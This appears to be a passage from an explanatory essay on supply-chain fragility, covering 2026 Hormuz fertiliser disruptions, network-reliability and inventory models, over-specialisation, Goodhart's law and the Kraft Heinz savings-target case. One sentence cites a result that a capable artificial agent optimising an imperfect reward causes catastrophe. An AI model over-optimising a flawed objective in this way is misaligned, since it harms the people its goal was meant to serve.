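Pooling works only while goods can move. In 2026 the war between Iran and the United States and Israel disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Gulf countries turn their cheap natural gas into urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, and export much of it. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reports an S&P Global estimate that the disruption affected 29% of the world's urea trade and nearly half of its trade in sulphur, which manufacturers use to make phosphate fertiliser.

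Fertiliser prices rose quickly. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reports that urea reached its highest price since 2022. Bhowmik's *Middle East crisis* (2026) reports that in July the World Trade Organization described fertiliser trade as "severely disrupted".

A share of trade can overstate the physical shortage, because many countries make fertiliser for their own farmers. If a third of all urea crossed borders, for instance, losing 29% of that trade would remove about a tenth of the world's supply. A country that imports all its urea from the Gulf would lose its entire supply. Buying from several Gulf producers would protect it against a breakdown at one factory but not against the closure of the strait, just as planting different hybrids didn't protect farmers whose corn all carried the same cytoplasm.

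Food price rises are harder to attribute to the closure of the strait. Crop prices were at their highest in three years by late July, but *Hormuz Closure And Black Sea Attacks Drive Crop Prices To Three-Year High* (Prior, 2026) also lists attacks in the Black Sea and extreme weather among the causes. Grain prices therefore can't be used to measure the effect of the fertiliser shortage alone.

In October the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization still expected the 2026 cereal harvest to be the second largest on record. This is good evidence that world food production could withstand at least the first months of a severe shock to one of its main inputs. It is weaker evidence about the full effect, because fertiliser that doesn't reach a farm this season reduces a harvest that may be months away. In June the head of the UN's agricultural development fund said the cost of fuel and fertiliser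 was leading farmers around the world to delay planting, according to The Irish Times' *UN agency chief warns of coming food crisis due to Iran war* (2026).

S&P Global expected the greater risk to come in 2027, if the disruption lasted. American forecasters also saw an 83% chance of a historically strong El Niño in the last three months of 2026. El Niño is a warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather in many farming regions, so if harvests are poor in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much of the loss came from a lack of fertiliser.

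By the autumn, UN officials were trying to arrange safe passage for fertiliser ships. In mid-October, one of them warned that parts of Asia and Africa could face a food crisis unless the United States and Iran agreed to the plan within weeks (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*). In November, the UN was still urging the two governments to let the shipments through. A senior official warned that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity (AFP, 2026, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*).

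A near-record harvest can coincide with 45 million more people in severe need, because trade distributes food and fertiliser by price. When urea becomes scarce, farmers who can pay more still get it, while others use less or plant later. The world's total harvest may then fall by only a few per cent while some villages lose much more of theirs. Total production doesn't show these local losses, just as average yield doesn't show whether farmers grow one crop variety or ten.

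## How separate firms' savings make a whole network fragile

American corn and infant formula were vulnerable because a single failure could reach the whole market. A network of thousands of small firms can be just as fragile, even if each has paid for a sensible amount of protection. A firm can produce only if its suppliers can, and those suppliers depend on others. When one firm makes itself more reliable, much of the benefit goes to firms further along the chain, which don't pay for it.

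### A network with an edge

Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2021), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model an economy of many small firms. Each firm needs *m* different inputs made to its own specifications, and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Each link to a supplier works with probability *x*, independently of the others. A link might fail because a shipment is late, workers strike or the supplier misunderstands the order. A firm can produce if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce.

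Let *r*, the reliability of the network, be the share of firms that can produce. A given supplier delivers with probability *xr*, because the supplier must be able to produce and the link must also work. All *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)^*n*, so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*. It needs all *m* inputs, which gives

*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

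The same *r* is on both sides because, in a very long chain, a firm's suppliers are in the same position as the firm itself.

With two inputs and two suppliers for each, we can solve the equation by hand. Writing *u* for *xr* turns it into *r* = *u*²(2 − *u*)². Since *r* is also *u*/*x*, any solution other than zero must satisfy

1/*x* = *u*(2 − *u*)²

The right-hand side has a maximum of 32/27, at *u* = 2/3. If *x* is below 27/32, or about 0.844, then 1/*x* exceeds that maximum and the only solution is *r* = 0. Reliability is 97% when *x* is 0.90, 86% when it is 0.85, and 79% when it is exactly 27/32, but zero when *x* is any lower.

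The first firms in the chain use generic materials that anyone can buy, so they can always produce. Their customers are a little less reliable, and reliability falls a little more at the next stage. Above the edge, these losses shrink from one stage to the next and reliability settles at a positive level, but below it reliability keeps falling. The table shows firms' reliability by the number of customised stages behind them.

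| Chance that a link works | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 83% | 79% | 24% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

A sudden drop to zero therefore requires extremely long chains. Elliott and colleagues prove their results for networks in which most chains are very long, whereas few real products can have fifty stages of custom-made parts behind them. In a real network, reliability would more likely fall steeply as *x* falls than drop suddenly to zero. A steep fall could still do great damage, because with ten stages a fall in *x* from 0.85 to 0.80 cuts reliability by half.

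The edge also depends on firms needing several inputs from particular suppliers. If each firm needed only one input, with two possible suppliers, reliability would be (2*x* − 1)/*x*², which falls smoothly to zero as *x* falls to 0.5. If firms instead picked their suppliers from a market containing only those able to produce, reliability would still be 95% at *x* = 0.844. Adding a third supplier for each input lowers the edge from 0.844 to about 0.65. Adding a third input, with two suppliers for each input, raises it to about 0.90.

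### Why firms stop at the edge

Firms can strengthen their links by visiting suppliers, querying odd instructions or looking for more partners. In the model, they decide how much to spend on this by weighing the cost against their own expected profit. If strong links are cheap, firms invest enough to keep the network safely above the edge. If they are very expensive, firms invest nothing and the network can't function. Elliott and colleagues prove that for a range of costs in between, firms invest just enough to leave the network almost exactly at the edge. The proof covers products with three or more inputs, and numerical checks suggest the result also holds for two.

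A planner who set *x* for every firm would never choose a point near the edge. Raising *x* from the edge to 0.85 increases reliability by about 7 percentage points, while an equal rise from 0.90 adds only about half a point. The cost of stronger links changes much less sharply, so if a network at the edge is worth its cost, the planner would do better with a slightly stronger one.

Each firm gets only a small part of that gain. Suppose every link works with probability 0.85, and one firm raises its own links to 0.86. Its chance of being able to produce rises from 86.3% to 87.2%. If all firms did the same, the chance would rise to 90.2%. Each firm would then gain 0.8 points from its own spending and 3 points from everyone else's, but it controls only its own spending. This is an externality that passes through the network, since a more reliable firm also helps its customers, their customers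 and so on.

Consumers also get part of the benefit when more firms can produce, which is another reason for firms to spend too little. A firm also has one incentive to spend too much. If it can produce when its rivals can't, it takes some of their sales, which benefits the firm but not society. Elliott and colleagues show that at the edge this incentive is always weaker than the two incentives to spend too little combined.

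As the network becomes less reliable, firms gain more from keeping backup links. Fewer rivals can produce, so each sale earns more, and suppliers fail more often, so backups are more useful. Near the edge, a tiny fall in *x* causes a large fall in reliability, so these incentives strengthen quickly and stop firms from cutting back enough to push the network below the edge. If links become somewhat more expensive, *x* therefore hardly changes, but reliability may fall a long way.

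The danger doesn't show in total output, because with so many firms, individual failures average out. Output stays steady until something slightly weakens all the links at once, such as tighter credit, slower commercial courts or an epidemic. Firms can't rebuild their links immediately, so production collapses. If a slight weakening is enough to make production of one product collapse, every product that uses it, directly or indirectly, fails too.

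Better forecasting wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Even when firms know that such a shock may come, the result still holds if the shock isn't too likely, because each firm still leaves much of the spending to others. These firms don't plan from a short record or cut protection to earn a bonus, so whether their failure is a case of Goodhart's law is a separate question.

### A critical level of stock

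Firms in this model can't use stock to get through a failed delivery, but stock is the main protection in Martin, Moran and colleagues' *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026). Each firm in their model needs inputs from *K* suppliers and can't replace one input with another, so the scarcest input limits its output. Every period, each firm's productivity rises or falls at random, independently of other firms' productivity. The standard deviation of the logarithm of productivity, σ, measures the size of these shocks.

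A firm with buffer κ orders enough to bring its stock up to κ + 1 periods of planned production, so κ = 0 is just-in-time. Part of the stock spoils each period. A supplier that can't fill all its orders shares what it has among its customers in proportion to what they ordered. Those customers may then have to produce less, which can leave their own customers short.

For any size of shock that the economy can survive, there is a critical level of stock. If firms hold more than this, shortages stay local and output recovers, but if they hold less, a large economy almost surely collapses eventually, even though no shock ever hits all firms at once. In simulations with six suppliers per firm, κ = 2.6 and 10% of stock spoiling each period, the economy became fragile once σ exceeded about 0.78. At that level, a period one standard deviation below normal would cut a firm's productivity by more than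 half. Swings that large may be plausible from day to day in a small workshop, but hardly from month to month in a whole industry.

Martin, Moran and colleagues also derive a formula for goods that spoil almost completely between periods. Let *h* be a firm's stock of each input after spoilage, as a multiple of what its planned production needs. Among a firm's *K* suppliers, the worst affected typically sees its productivity fall to about e^(−2σ√ln *K*) of its previous level. Spare stock offsets the fall by a factor of *h*. If *h* × e^(−2σ√ln *K*) is greater than 1, a shortage shrinks from one period to the next, and if it is less than 1, the shortage grows. The critical level is therefore

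*h* = e^(2σ√ln *K*)

With 20 inputs and σ = 0.2, which means a fairly bad period cuts productivity by 18%, firms must hold about twice what they need. With 100 inputs, they must hold about 2.4 times what they need, because the worst of 100 suppliers usually does worse than the worst of 20.

An economy can run for a long time after its stocks have become too small. In the same version of the model, the time to collapse is roughly σ_c/(σ − σ_c), where σ is the shock size and σ_c is the largest shock size that the stock can withstand. If shocks are 10% larger than σ_c, the collapse takes about ten periods, and if they are 1% larger, it takes about a hundred. Here too, a long period without a collapse is weak evidence that the stock is sufficient.

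This economy shows some warning signs, unlike the network at the edge in the earlier model. As stocks fall towards the critical level, total output swings more, and in a very large economy the swings grow without limit. Halving the distance between σ and its critical value makes output about 45% more volatile relative to productivity when goods spoil slowly, and nearly four times as volatile when they spoil fast.

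Holding more stock doesn't always help, because firms have to replace what spoils and the economy can produce only a limited amount. If shocks are large enough, no level of stock can prevent a collapse.

Switching suppliers can remove the fragile region. Suppose a firm needs *K* inputs, has *M* possible suppliers for each, and buys each period from whichever is producing most. If each supplier is independently as likely to have a bad period as a good one, all *M* suppliers of a given input have a bad period with probability 1/2^*M*. On average, *K*/2^*M* inputs then have no supplier doing well. This average is below 1 when *M* is greater than log₂ *K*. For ten inputs the threshold is about 3.3, so four suppliers per input are enough.

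This result holds only if firms switch suppliers immediately and suppliers fail independently, and Martin, Moran and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic. A pandemic can close all four suppliers at once. A list of alternative suppliers doesn't help a firm that takes three months to approve a new part if the shortage spreads in three weeks. Martin, Moran and colleagues also cite a study of French importers in 2020 as evidence that firms with more suppliers lost less, but that study found that buying from several countries made no measurable difference.

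### Does competition push firms to the edge?

Some physicists believe that economies tend towards such critical points through self-organised criticality, which the physicist Per Bak and colleagues illustrated with a pile of sand. Suppose each rolling grain dislodges *R* others on average. An avalanche then involves an average of two grains if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and a hundred if it is 0.99. At *R* = 1, most avalanches are still small, but a few are enormous. Sand falling slowly onto the pile makes it steeper and raises *R*, until a landslide flattens it and lowers *R*. The pile therefore keeps returning to its critical slope without anyone adjusting it.

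While stocks are well above the critical level, crises are so rare that firms can cut their stocks without visible harm. They keep cutting until a crisis comes, then hold more for a while. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* describes the same cycle on railways, where operators trim the spare time in their timetables until a major breakdown leads regulators to impose safeguards.

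For stock, however, this is still only an argument. Martin, Moran and colleagues write that competition pushes firms to save on buffers, but their model has no cost for holding stock, and they set κ themselves instead of letting the simulated firms choose it. A real firm loses sales when it runs out of parts, so it has its own reasons to hold stock, like the factory that faced a six-week stoppage. Whether such firms would together hold more or less than the critical level depends on costs that the model leaves out.

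An older model has a similar gap. In 1993 Bak and three co-authors arranged firms on a square grid, where each bought from exactly two others and made either two units or none. Orders spread through the grid in avalanches of all sizes. But Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who co-developed the inventory model, points out in the same review that Bak and his colleagues chose the production rules to make the system critical. They did not explain how real supply chains would become critical.

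Elliott and colleagues come closest to filling the gap, because the firms in their model choose how much protection to buy. But their result is more limited than the sandpile analogy suggests. Competing firms reach the critical point only when strong links are neither very cheap nor very expensive, and an economy may contain many networks that are far from it.

Bouchaud also argues from the size of economic fluctuations. If an economy had a million firms of equal size, and the output of each varied independently by 20% a year, total output would vary by only 0.02%. American growth since 1950 has averaged about 3% a year, with a typical deviation of 2.5 points, according to *Non-Equilibrium Economics*. Something must keep individual firms' ups and downs from cancelling out. Cascades near a critical point could do this, but so could a few companies so large that their own troubles affect national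 output, a shock that hits every firm, or firms that overreact to one another and produce cycles without being near a critical point. Volatile growth is therefore weak evidence that supply networks are close to collapse.

### Specialised parts

Firms can also make a network fragile by the way they design their products. A part made for one car model may work better than a standard part, but fewer carmakers can use it, and a carmaker that loses its supplier will take longer to find another part that fits. *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2026) shows that whenever a finished product needs more than one part, suppliers make those parts too specialised.

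Suppose a product needs two parts from different suppliers. Each supplier chooses a degree of specialisation *s* between 0 and 1. The part adds *s* to the value of the product but fits only a share 1 − *s* of buyers. A supplier that considers only its own part maximises *s*(1 − *s*) and chooses *s* = 1/2. But when a part doesn't fit, the buyer can't make the product and doesn't buy the other part either. To maximise their combined value, 2*s*(1 − *s*)², both suppliers would have to choose *s* = 1/3.

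| | Each supplier considers only its own part | Suppliers maximise combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a finished product | 1 | 0.67 |
| Chance that a buyer finds both parts in a given period | 25% | 44% |
| Average time to restart after losing both suppliers | 4 periods | 2.25 periods |
| Expected value per search | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Each product that a firm manages to make is worth 50% more in the first column, so the specialised chain seems better while deliveries continue. But the specialised chain takes nearly twice as long to recover. The problem disappears when there is only one part, because a supplier whose part doesn't fit loses the whole value of the sale and has every reason to take that loss into account.

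A price agreed between supplier and buyer can't correct this, because the other supplier is harmed precisely when no sale takes place. In a version of the model with lasting relationships, Ferrari and Pesaresi find a second externality that makes suppliers specialise too little, but it is weaker than the first whenever a product needs several parts. They also report that firms over-specialise even when they can hold stock or buy the same part from several suppliers.

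In that version, the weakest link is the supplier most likely to both fail and be impossible to replace, which isn't necessarily the one most likely to fail. Suppliers who seldom fail have more to gain from tailoring their parts to existing customers, so the most dependable supplier may be the hardest to replace. In that case, a firm that ranked its suppliers by past failures would put its buffers in the wrong place.

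### Evidence from real disruptions

In the models, a firm needs all its inputs and can't quickly replace a supplier. There is good evidence that this is true of real firms. Barrot and Sauvagnat's 2016 study of American firms, *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, examined what happens when a natural disaster hits a supplier. According to Elliott and colleagues, it found that the disaster severely disrupts production at the supplier's customers and also hurts those customers' other suppliers.

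The customer's other suppliers lost business after the disaster, as one would expect if the customer needed all its inputs together and bought less of everything when one was missing. If they had been selling substitutes for the missing input, they should have gained business. In Ferrari and Pesaresi's model, one specialised supplier harms another in the same way. The study of the disaster also suggests that firms need several quarters to adjust their supply relationships. Many French importers found new sources faster than that in 2020, so the speed of replacement probably varies a good deal with the product.

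In a 2020 study, Carvalho and colleagues found that the effects of Japan's 2011 earthquake passed through supply networks to places far from the damage, which fits Toyota's experience. The effects of strikes can spread in the same way. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants, costing the company $2.83 billion in earnings.

None of this shows that any network was near an edge. Shocks also pass from supplier to customer in networks far from the edge, and a large shock can cause large losses anywhere. Showing that a network was at the edge would require finding a small, general weakening of supply links that caused a much larger fall in output. Bouchaud concedes in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* that there are "many more narratives than hard empirical evidence" for critical points in economies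 and markets. *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, published nearly two years later, repeats this concession and adds that there is still no conclusive evidence.

The pandemic counts somewhat against the strongest version of the theory. Elliott and colleagues give it as an example of a shock that weakens supply links in general, and it was a large one. Yet American output fell by only about 2% in 2020, and the French importers caught up within months. If much of the economy had been at the edge, output should have fallen far more. Government support may have softened the fall, and firms may have repaired their links faster than the model allows. There may also have been only a few networks at the edge, which the theory permits.

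The closest thing to a direct measurement concerns prices. When one firm raises its prices, its customers may have to raise theirs, and so on down the chain. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* reports that researchers fitted a model of these cascades to data and found that each price rise sets off about 0.9 others on average. By the sandpile arithmetic, the average cascade would involve about ten price rises. But firms can raise prices without running out of parts, so this doesn't show how close production is to a collapse. A comparable estimate for missed deliveries would need records of which firm supplies which and when each ran short.

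## Which forms of Goodhart's law fit supply chains

A firm may end up without a buffer because it relied on a bad measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail. In regressional failure, the measure contains noise, so a manager who picks the highest score also picks some of the noise. In extremal failure, the manager pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In causal failure, the manager's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. In adversarial failure, someone with other aims exploits the measure. All four occur in supply chains, but they don't all make a firm more fragile.

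### Choosing the best of a hundred bids

Suppose a buyer scores 100 bids from suppliers. Each score is the bid's true merit plus an error, both drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning bid scores about 3.5. Merit and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of that score, and a buyer who expects a supplier worth 3.5 gets one worth about 1.8.

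James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. The scoring errors average zero across all bids, but a bid with a lucky error is more likely to win. The average disappointment grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about two with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

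The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better, but by less than the original paper reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. It is this large even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

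They correct for this by combining each score with the value expected beforehand. For the 100 bids, that means halving every score, which corrects the buyer's expectations but leaves the same bid in first place. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose an established supplier scores 2 with an error of 0.5 standard deviations, and a newcomer scores 4 with an error of 2. The best estimate of merit is the score divided by one plus the error's variance, which gives 1.6 for the established supplier and 0.8 for the newcomer.

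Clean safety records have the same flaw. Suppose half of all suppliers have a 2% chance of closing in any year and half have a 6% chance. A buyer who accepts only suppliers with ten years of uninterrupted deliveries sees a closure rate of zero, but the true rate among them is about 3.6% a year, slightly below the 4% average for all suppliers.

Regressional failure alone doesn't make further optimisation harmful, however. If the buyer had 1,000 bids instead of 100, the winner would score about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3. The gap between score and worth would be larger, but the winner would still be worth more than the winner of 100 bids. We need one of the other kinds to explain why a firm can become worse off by cutting its costs further.

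### Stock below the levels managers had observed

For a long time, firms with low stock tended to get good results. *Does Inventory Productivity Predict Future Stock Returns?* examined listed American retailers from 1985 to 2010. Investors who bought shares in firms with high inventory turnover and sold shares in firms with low turnover would have earned over 1% a month more than a standard model of share returns predicts. A manager could reasonably take low stock as a sign of a well-run firm, at least within the range firms then held.

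Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two types. In one, people use a simplified rule that was accurate enough in the range they observed but becomes inaccurate beyond it. In the other, the relationship itself changes at some point, as it does for the factory facing a six-week stoppage. A manager who had only held between six and twelve weeks of parts would have seen every cut help, and would have no warning that cutting below six weeks would do harm.

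Something similar may happen in real firms. *What Actually Happened to the Inventories of American Companies* covers listed manufacturers from 1981 to 2000, when the median firm cut its stock from 96 days' worth to 81. Firms with unusually high stock had poor long-term share returns, firms with slightly below-average stock had good returns, and firms with the lowest stock had ordinary returns. Chuang, Oliva and Heim found a similar pattern among American retailers from 2000 to 2013, where operating efficiency rose and then fell as stock got leaner.

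Other results suggest that few manufacturers have become too lean. Isaksson and Seifert also found that profits peak at a certain level of leanness, but the peak was often at the extreme end of their sample, so most firms could still have raised their profits by getting leaner. In a 2011 study, Eroglu and Hofer found that lean stock had no significant effect on performance in a third of 54 industries, according to IndustryWeek.

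Isaksson and Seifert's data end in 2008, before the Japanese earthquake, the pandemic and the chip shortage. Data with more supply shocks might put the peak at a higher level of stock. But some of the firms with the lowest stock may have been short of cash, and if so, their ordinary returns had little to do with leanness. Extremal failure is therefore plausible for the leanest firms, but there is no good evidence of it for the typical firm.

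### Cutting stock without removing the need for it

A plant with reliable machines and punctual suppliers needs little stock and tends to make good profits. If managers make the machines more reliable and then hold fewer spare parts, profits rise as stock falls. But if they cut stock without first improving reliability, the machines break down as often as before.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, though it needn't involve deceit. The manager sets the measure directly and leaves the causes of good performance unchanged. The Minnesota generator maker that ran short of brackets after cutting its stock seems to be an example, since its supply evidently wasn't reliable enough for the lower stock level.

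Acting on a measure can also destroy the thing it measured. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. A buyer can do the same by moving every order to the most punctual supplier, which was punctual partly because it had capacity to spare. The extra orders use up that capacity and cause delays. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average order takes 1/(1 − *u*) times as long as the work itself, where *u* is the share of the supplier's capacity in use. That is five times as long with 80% of capacity in use, and twenty times as long with 95%. The buyer also now depends on a single supplier, so this failure does make the supply more fragile.

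### Savings targets at Kraft Heinz

A well-documented adversarial case began after the food companies Kraft and Heinz merged in 2015. The new company set its buyers targets for savings negotiated with suppliers. Cooley PubCo (2021), a legal blog, summarises the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Yearly savings on supplier contracts carried the most weight in the chief procurement officer's performance targets. By 2017 the easy savings from the merger had run out and many ingredients were getting more expensive, but the company did not lower its targets.

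Some buyers responded by taking money early and promising to pay it back later. In 2017 a sugar supplier agreed to pay Kraft Heinz $2 million in exchange for a three-year contract extension and future purchases, and Kraft Heinz agreed to repay it through higher sugar prices over those three years. The deal saved nothing, yet the company recorded the full $2 million as a saving that August. The lawyers who handled procurement contracts had a financial reason not to object, because their own pay depended partly on helping to cut costs.

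Kraft Heinz later corrected $208 million of wrongly recorded savings from nearly 300 transactions, according to the SEC (2021). The company paid a $62 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, but it said that some employees had manipulated supplier agreements to reach targets that determined their bonuses. It also said that the 59 transactions in the SEC's order had not changed its main measure of earnings by more than 1% in any period.

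Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In both cases, the people the incentive was meant to guide found an unforeseen way to raise the measure.

Kraft Heinz is good evidence of gaming but poor evidence that gaming makes supply fragile. The false savings misled investors but did not leave the factories without sugar, and a longer contract might even have made deliveries more secure. *Factors Associated with the Year-End Decline in Working Capital* found that year-end cuts in working capital correlate with the benchmarks for managers' pay and with analysts' cash-flow forecasts, but these cuts are temporary, so they are also poor evidence of fragility. A manager can fake a saving and leave the buffer in place, or can make the firm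 more fragile by really removing the buffer, which deceives no one.

Measuring performance can still be useful to firms despite gaming. The handbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) cites research in which shared measures improved performance and cooperation across supply chains. It also reports that gaming is most pronounced with short-term targets, such as quarterly or yearly ones.

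### Weak, strong and benign versions of the law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

*M* = *G* + ξ

where *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They consider all the options whose measure is above some threshold, and ask what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the answer depends on how common very large discrepancies are.

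For example, suppose half of all suppliers have a merit of 10 and half have a merit of 0. A buyer sees a score, which is each supplier's merit plus an error, and accepts only suppliers whose score is above a threshold. In one version, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. In the other, they have a heavy tail, and the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1.

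| Lowest score accepted | Good suppliers among those accepted, bell-curve errors | Good suppliers among those accepted, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 51% |

With the bell curve, an error above 20 is about 700 times rarer than one above 10, so almost every supplier that scores over 20 is a good one. With the heavy tail, an error above 1,000 is only 3% rarer than one above 990, so a score over 1,000 is a sign of an extreme error and is almost no evidence of merit.

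El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the measure and the goal become almost uncorrelated among the selected options, so that further optimisation is useless. They call it strong when the correlation becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm. The heavy-tailed errors in the table produce the strong version, because beyond a score of 11 a stricter buyer gets worse suppliers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than about the top 14% can be counterproductive if the discrepancy between measure and goal is heavy-tailed.

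If the errors are independent of the goal, though, even the strictest selection is no worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which is mainly about training language models, proves this for errors with a much heavier tail than the goal. It also proves that if the errors have a light enough tail, selection can raise an unbounded goal without limit.

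Such a relationship matters even without heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, very good and very bad options have exact scores, while the scores of middling options have bell-curve errors that average zero. The highest scores then all belong to middling options, so strict selection gains nothing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They show that if the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising as the threshold rises, even though its correlation with the measure falls to zero among the selected options. They call this case benign. The same happens with the hundred bids, where more competition leads to more disappointment but also a better supplier.

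Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" more narrowly than the 2024 paper, for cases where optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. By their definitions, the heavy-tailed column in the table shows only the weak form, because its values level off at the random share of 50%. Their one example of the strong form has a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is low. In that example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so the thickness of the tail does not reliably indicate the harm.

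Limited optimisation of a poor measure can still help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in a model of an artificial agent with an imperfect reward, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while a sufficiently limited one improves on the present level of performance. The factory likewise gained when it cut its stock of parts from twelve weeks' supply to six.

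### Whether the theorems apply to supply shocks

Suppose *M* is a firm's result over a period without supply shocks and *G* is its result when shocks can happen. The discrepancy between them is then the loss from the shocks. For a factory with no buffer, this loss is zero in most years and very large in a few. If a few stoppages last far longer than the rest, or spread to far more firms, the discrepancy also has a heavy tail.

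The theorems don't apply directly, however, because their tail describes differences between options, while a supply shock is rare across years. If all of a firm's options would suffer equally in a shock, choosing the cheapest does no harm, however severe the shock. The tail across options is heavy only if a few of them have far greater hidden exposure than the rest.

In the theorems, a large discrepancy also raises an option's score and so makes it more likely to be chosen, but a future disaster doesn't improve a firm's accounts today. If two firms each save $1 million by cutting stock, their recorded savings are equal, even if a closure would cost one of them a hundred times as much as the other. The savings are also limited because a firm can't cut its stock below zero, whereas the theorems describe what happens as the threshold keeps rising.

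The independence assumption also fails, because the same cut produces both the saving and the exposure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that when algorithms are used in the real world, the large discrepancies may be the cases in which the goal turns out very badly, and that their theorems then don't apply.

The factory shows that this dependence can do harm without any help from a heavy tail. Below six weeks of cover, each week removed improves the measure by 1, worsens the goal by 0.6 and so widens the discrepancy by 1.6. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for bell curves gives the same slope. With *a* for the variance of the goal, *b* for the variance of the discrepancy and *c* for their covariance, each unit gained on the measure changes the goal by

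(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

For cover between zero and six weeks, *a*, *b* and *c* are in the proportions 0.36, 2.56 and −0.96, which gives −0.6. The benign result doesn't hold here because the discrepancy varies more than the goal and moves in the opposite direction.

Heavy tails still matter because they make the worst losses larger and a short record more misleading, but the harm from over-optimisation comes mainly from the link between saving and exposure. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. For supply losses, these studies would have to compare many firms' exposure as well as many years of disruptions.

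### Three explanations for a missing buffer

One can object that lean supply chains aren't a case of Goodhart's law. Low stock keeps saving money year after year, so the relationship between the measure and its goal doesn't visibly collapse. Managers also know that fires happen, and Isaksson and Seifert's results suggest that most manufacturers could have gone leaner. When a supplier closes, outsiders notice the loss but not the decades of savings that came before it.

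This objection is right that a large loss doesn't by itself show that anyone used a bad measure. Goodhart's law explains the loss only if the measure left out something the decider cares about. Alternatively, the loss may fall mostly on other people, or the decider may have rightly accepted a risk and been unlucky.

The stoppage example has a version of each. If a factory loses 40 for each uncovered week, holding no buffer is a mistake by its own standards. If it loses 20, holding none is the right choice as long as nobody else is harmed. But if its customers lose another 20, the factory gains by leaving them exposed.

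| Explanation | Decider's own expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | What should change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure omits a risk | More than the buffer costs | More than the buffer costs | Telling the decider about the risk |
| The loss falls on others | Less than the buffer costs | More than the buffer costs | Making the decider pay for others' losses |
| The risk was worth taking | Less than the buffer costs | Less than the buffer costs | Only new facts about the costs or the odds |

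The firms in Elliott and colleagues' network model belong in the second row. They spend too little on reliable links even when they know the odds, so their fragility isn't a case of Goodhart's law. A manager who cuts stock to earn a bonus is harder to classify. The owners bear the loss, but they chose the measure that sets the bonus, so the fault is still in their measure.

The best evidence comes from before the shock. A written estimate of the chance and cost of a closure would suggest that the firm accepted the risk knowingly, while years of reports that cover only stock levels would suggest that it overlooked the risk. Researchers could also compare firms that bear their customers' losses, for example through contract penalties, with firms that don't. If only those facing penalties hold buffers, the others are probably leaving the loss to their customers.

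A firm's behaviour after a shock is less reliable evidence. A firm that starts to pay for a buffer may be correcting an oversight, may have learned that closures are more likely than anyone could have known beforehand, or may be overreacting to a recent disaster.

Toyota's chip stocks fit the first explanation fairly well. Toyota bore much of the cost of its lost production in 2011, so it had its own reason to prevent a repeat. After the earthquake it was still identifying some of the firms that supplied its suppliers, so its measures can't have fully covered its exposure to them. It then paid for its suppliers' chip stocks for about ten years, even though a manager could have cut them to save money, so this was probably not just a reaction to a recent disaster. But there is no sign that Toyota had been running down its chip stocks to meet a target. It could have been exposed just because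 it didn't know all of its indirect suppliers, even without any pressure to improve a measure.

Toyota chose not to hold more of most other parts, partly because of the cost, and seems to have accepted the risk deliberately. It therefore had low stocks for different reasons, and judging "lean production" as a whole would obscure the difference.

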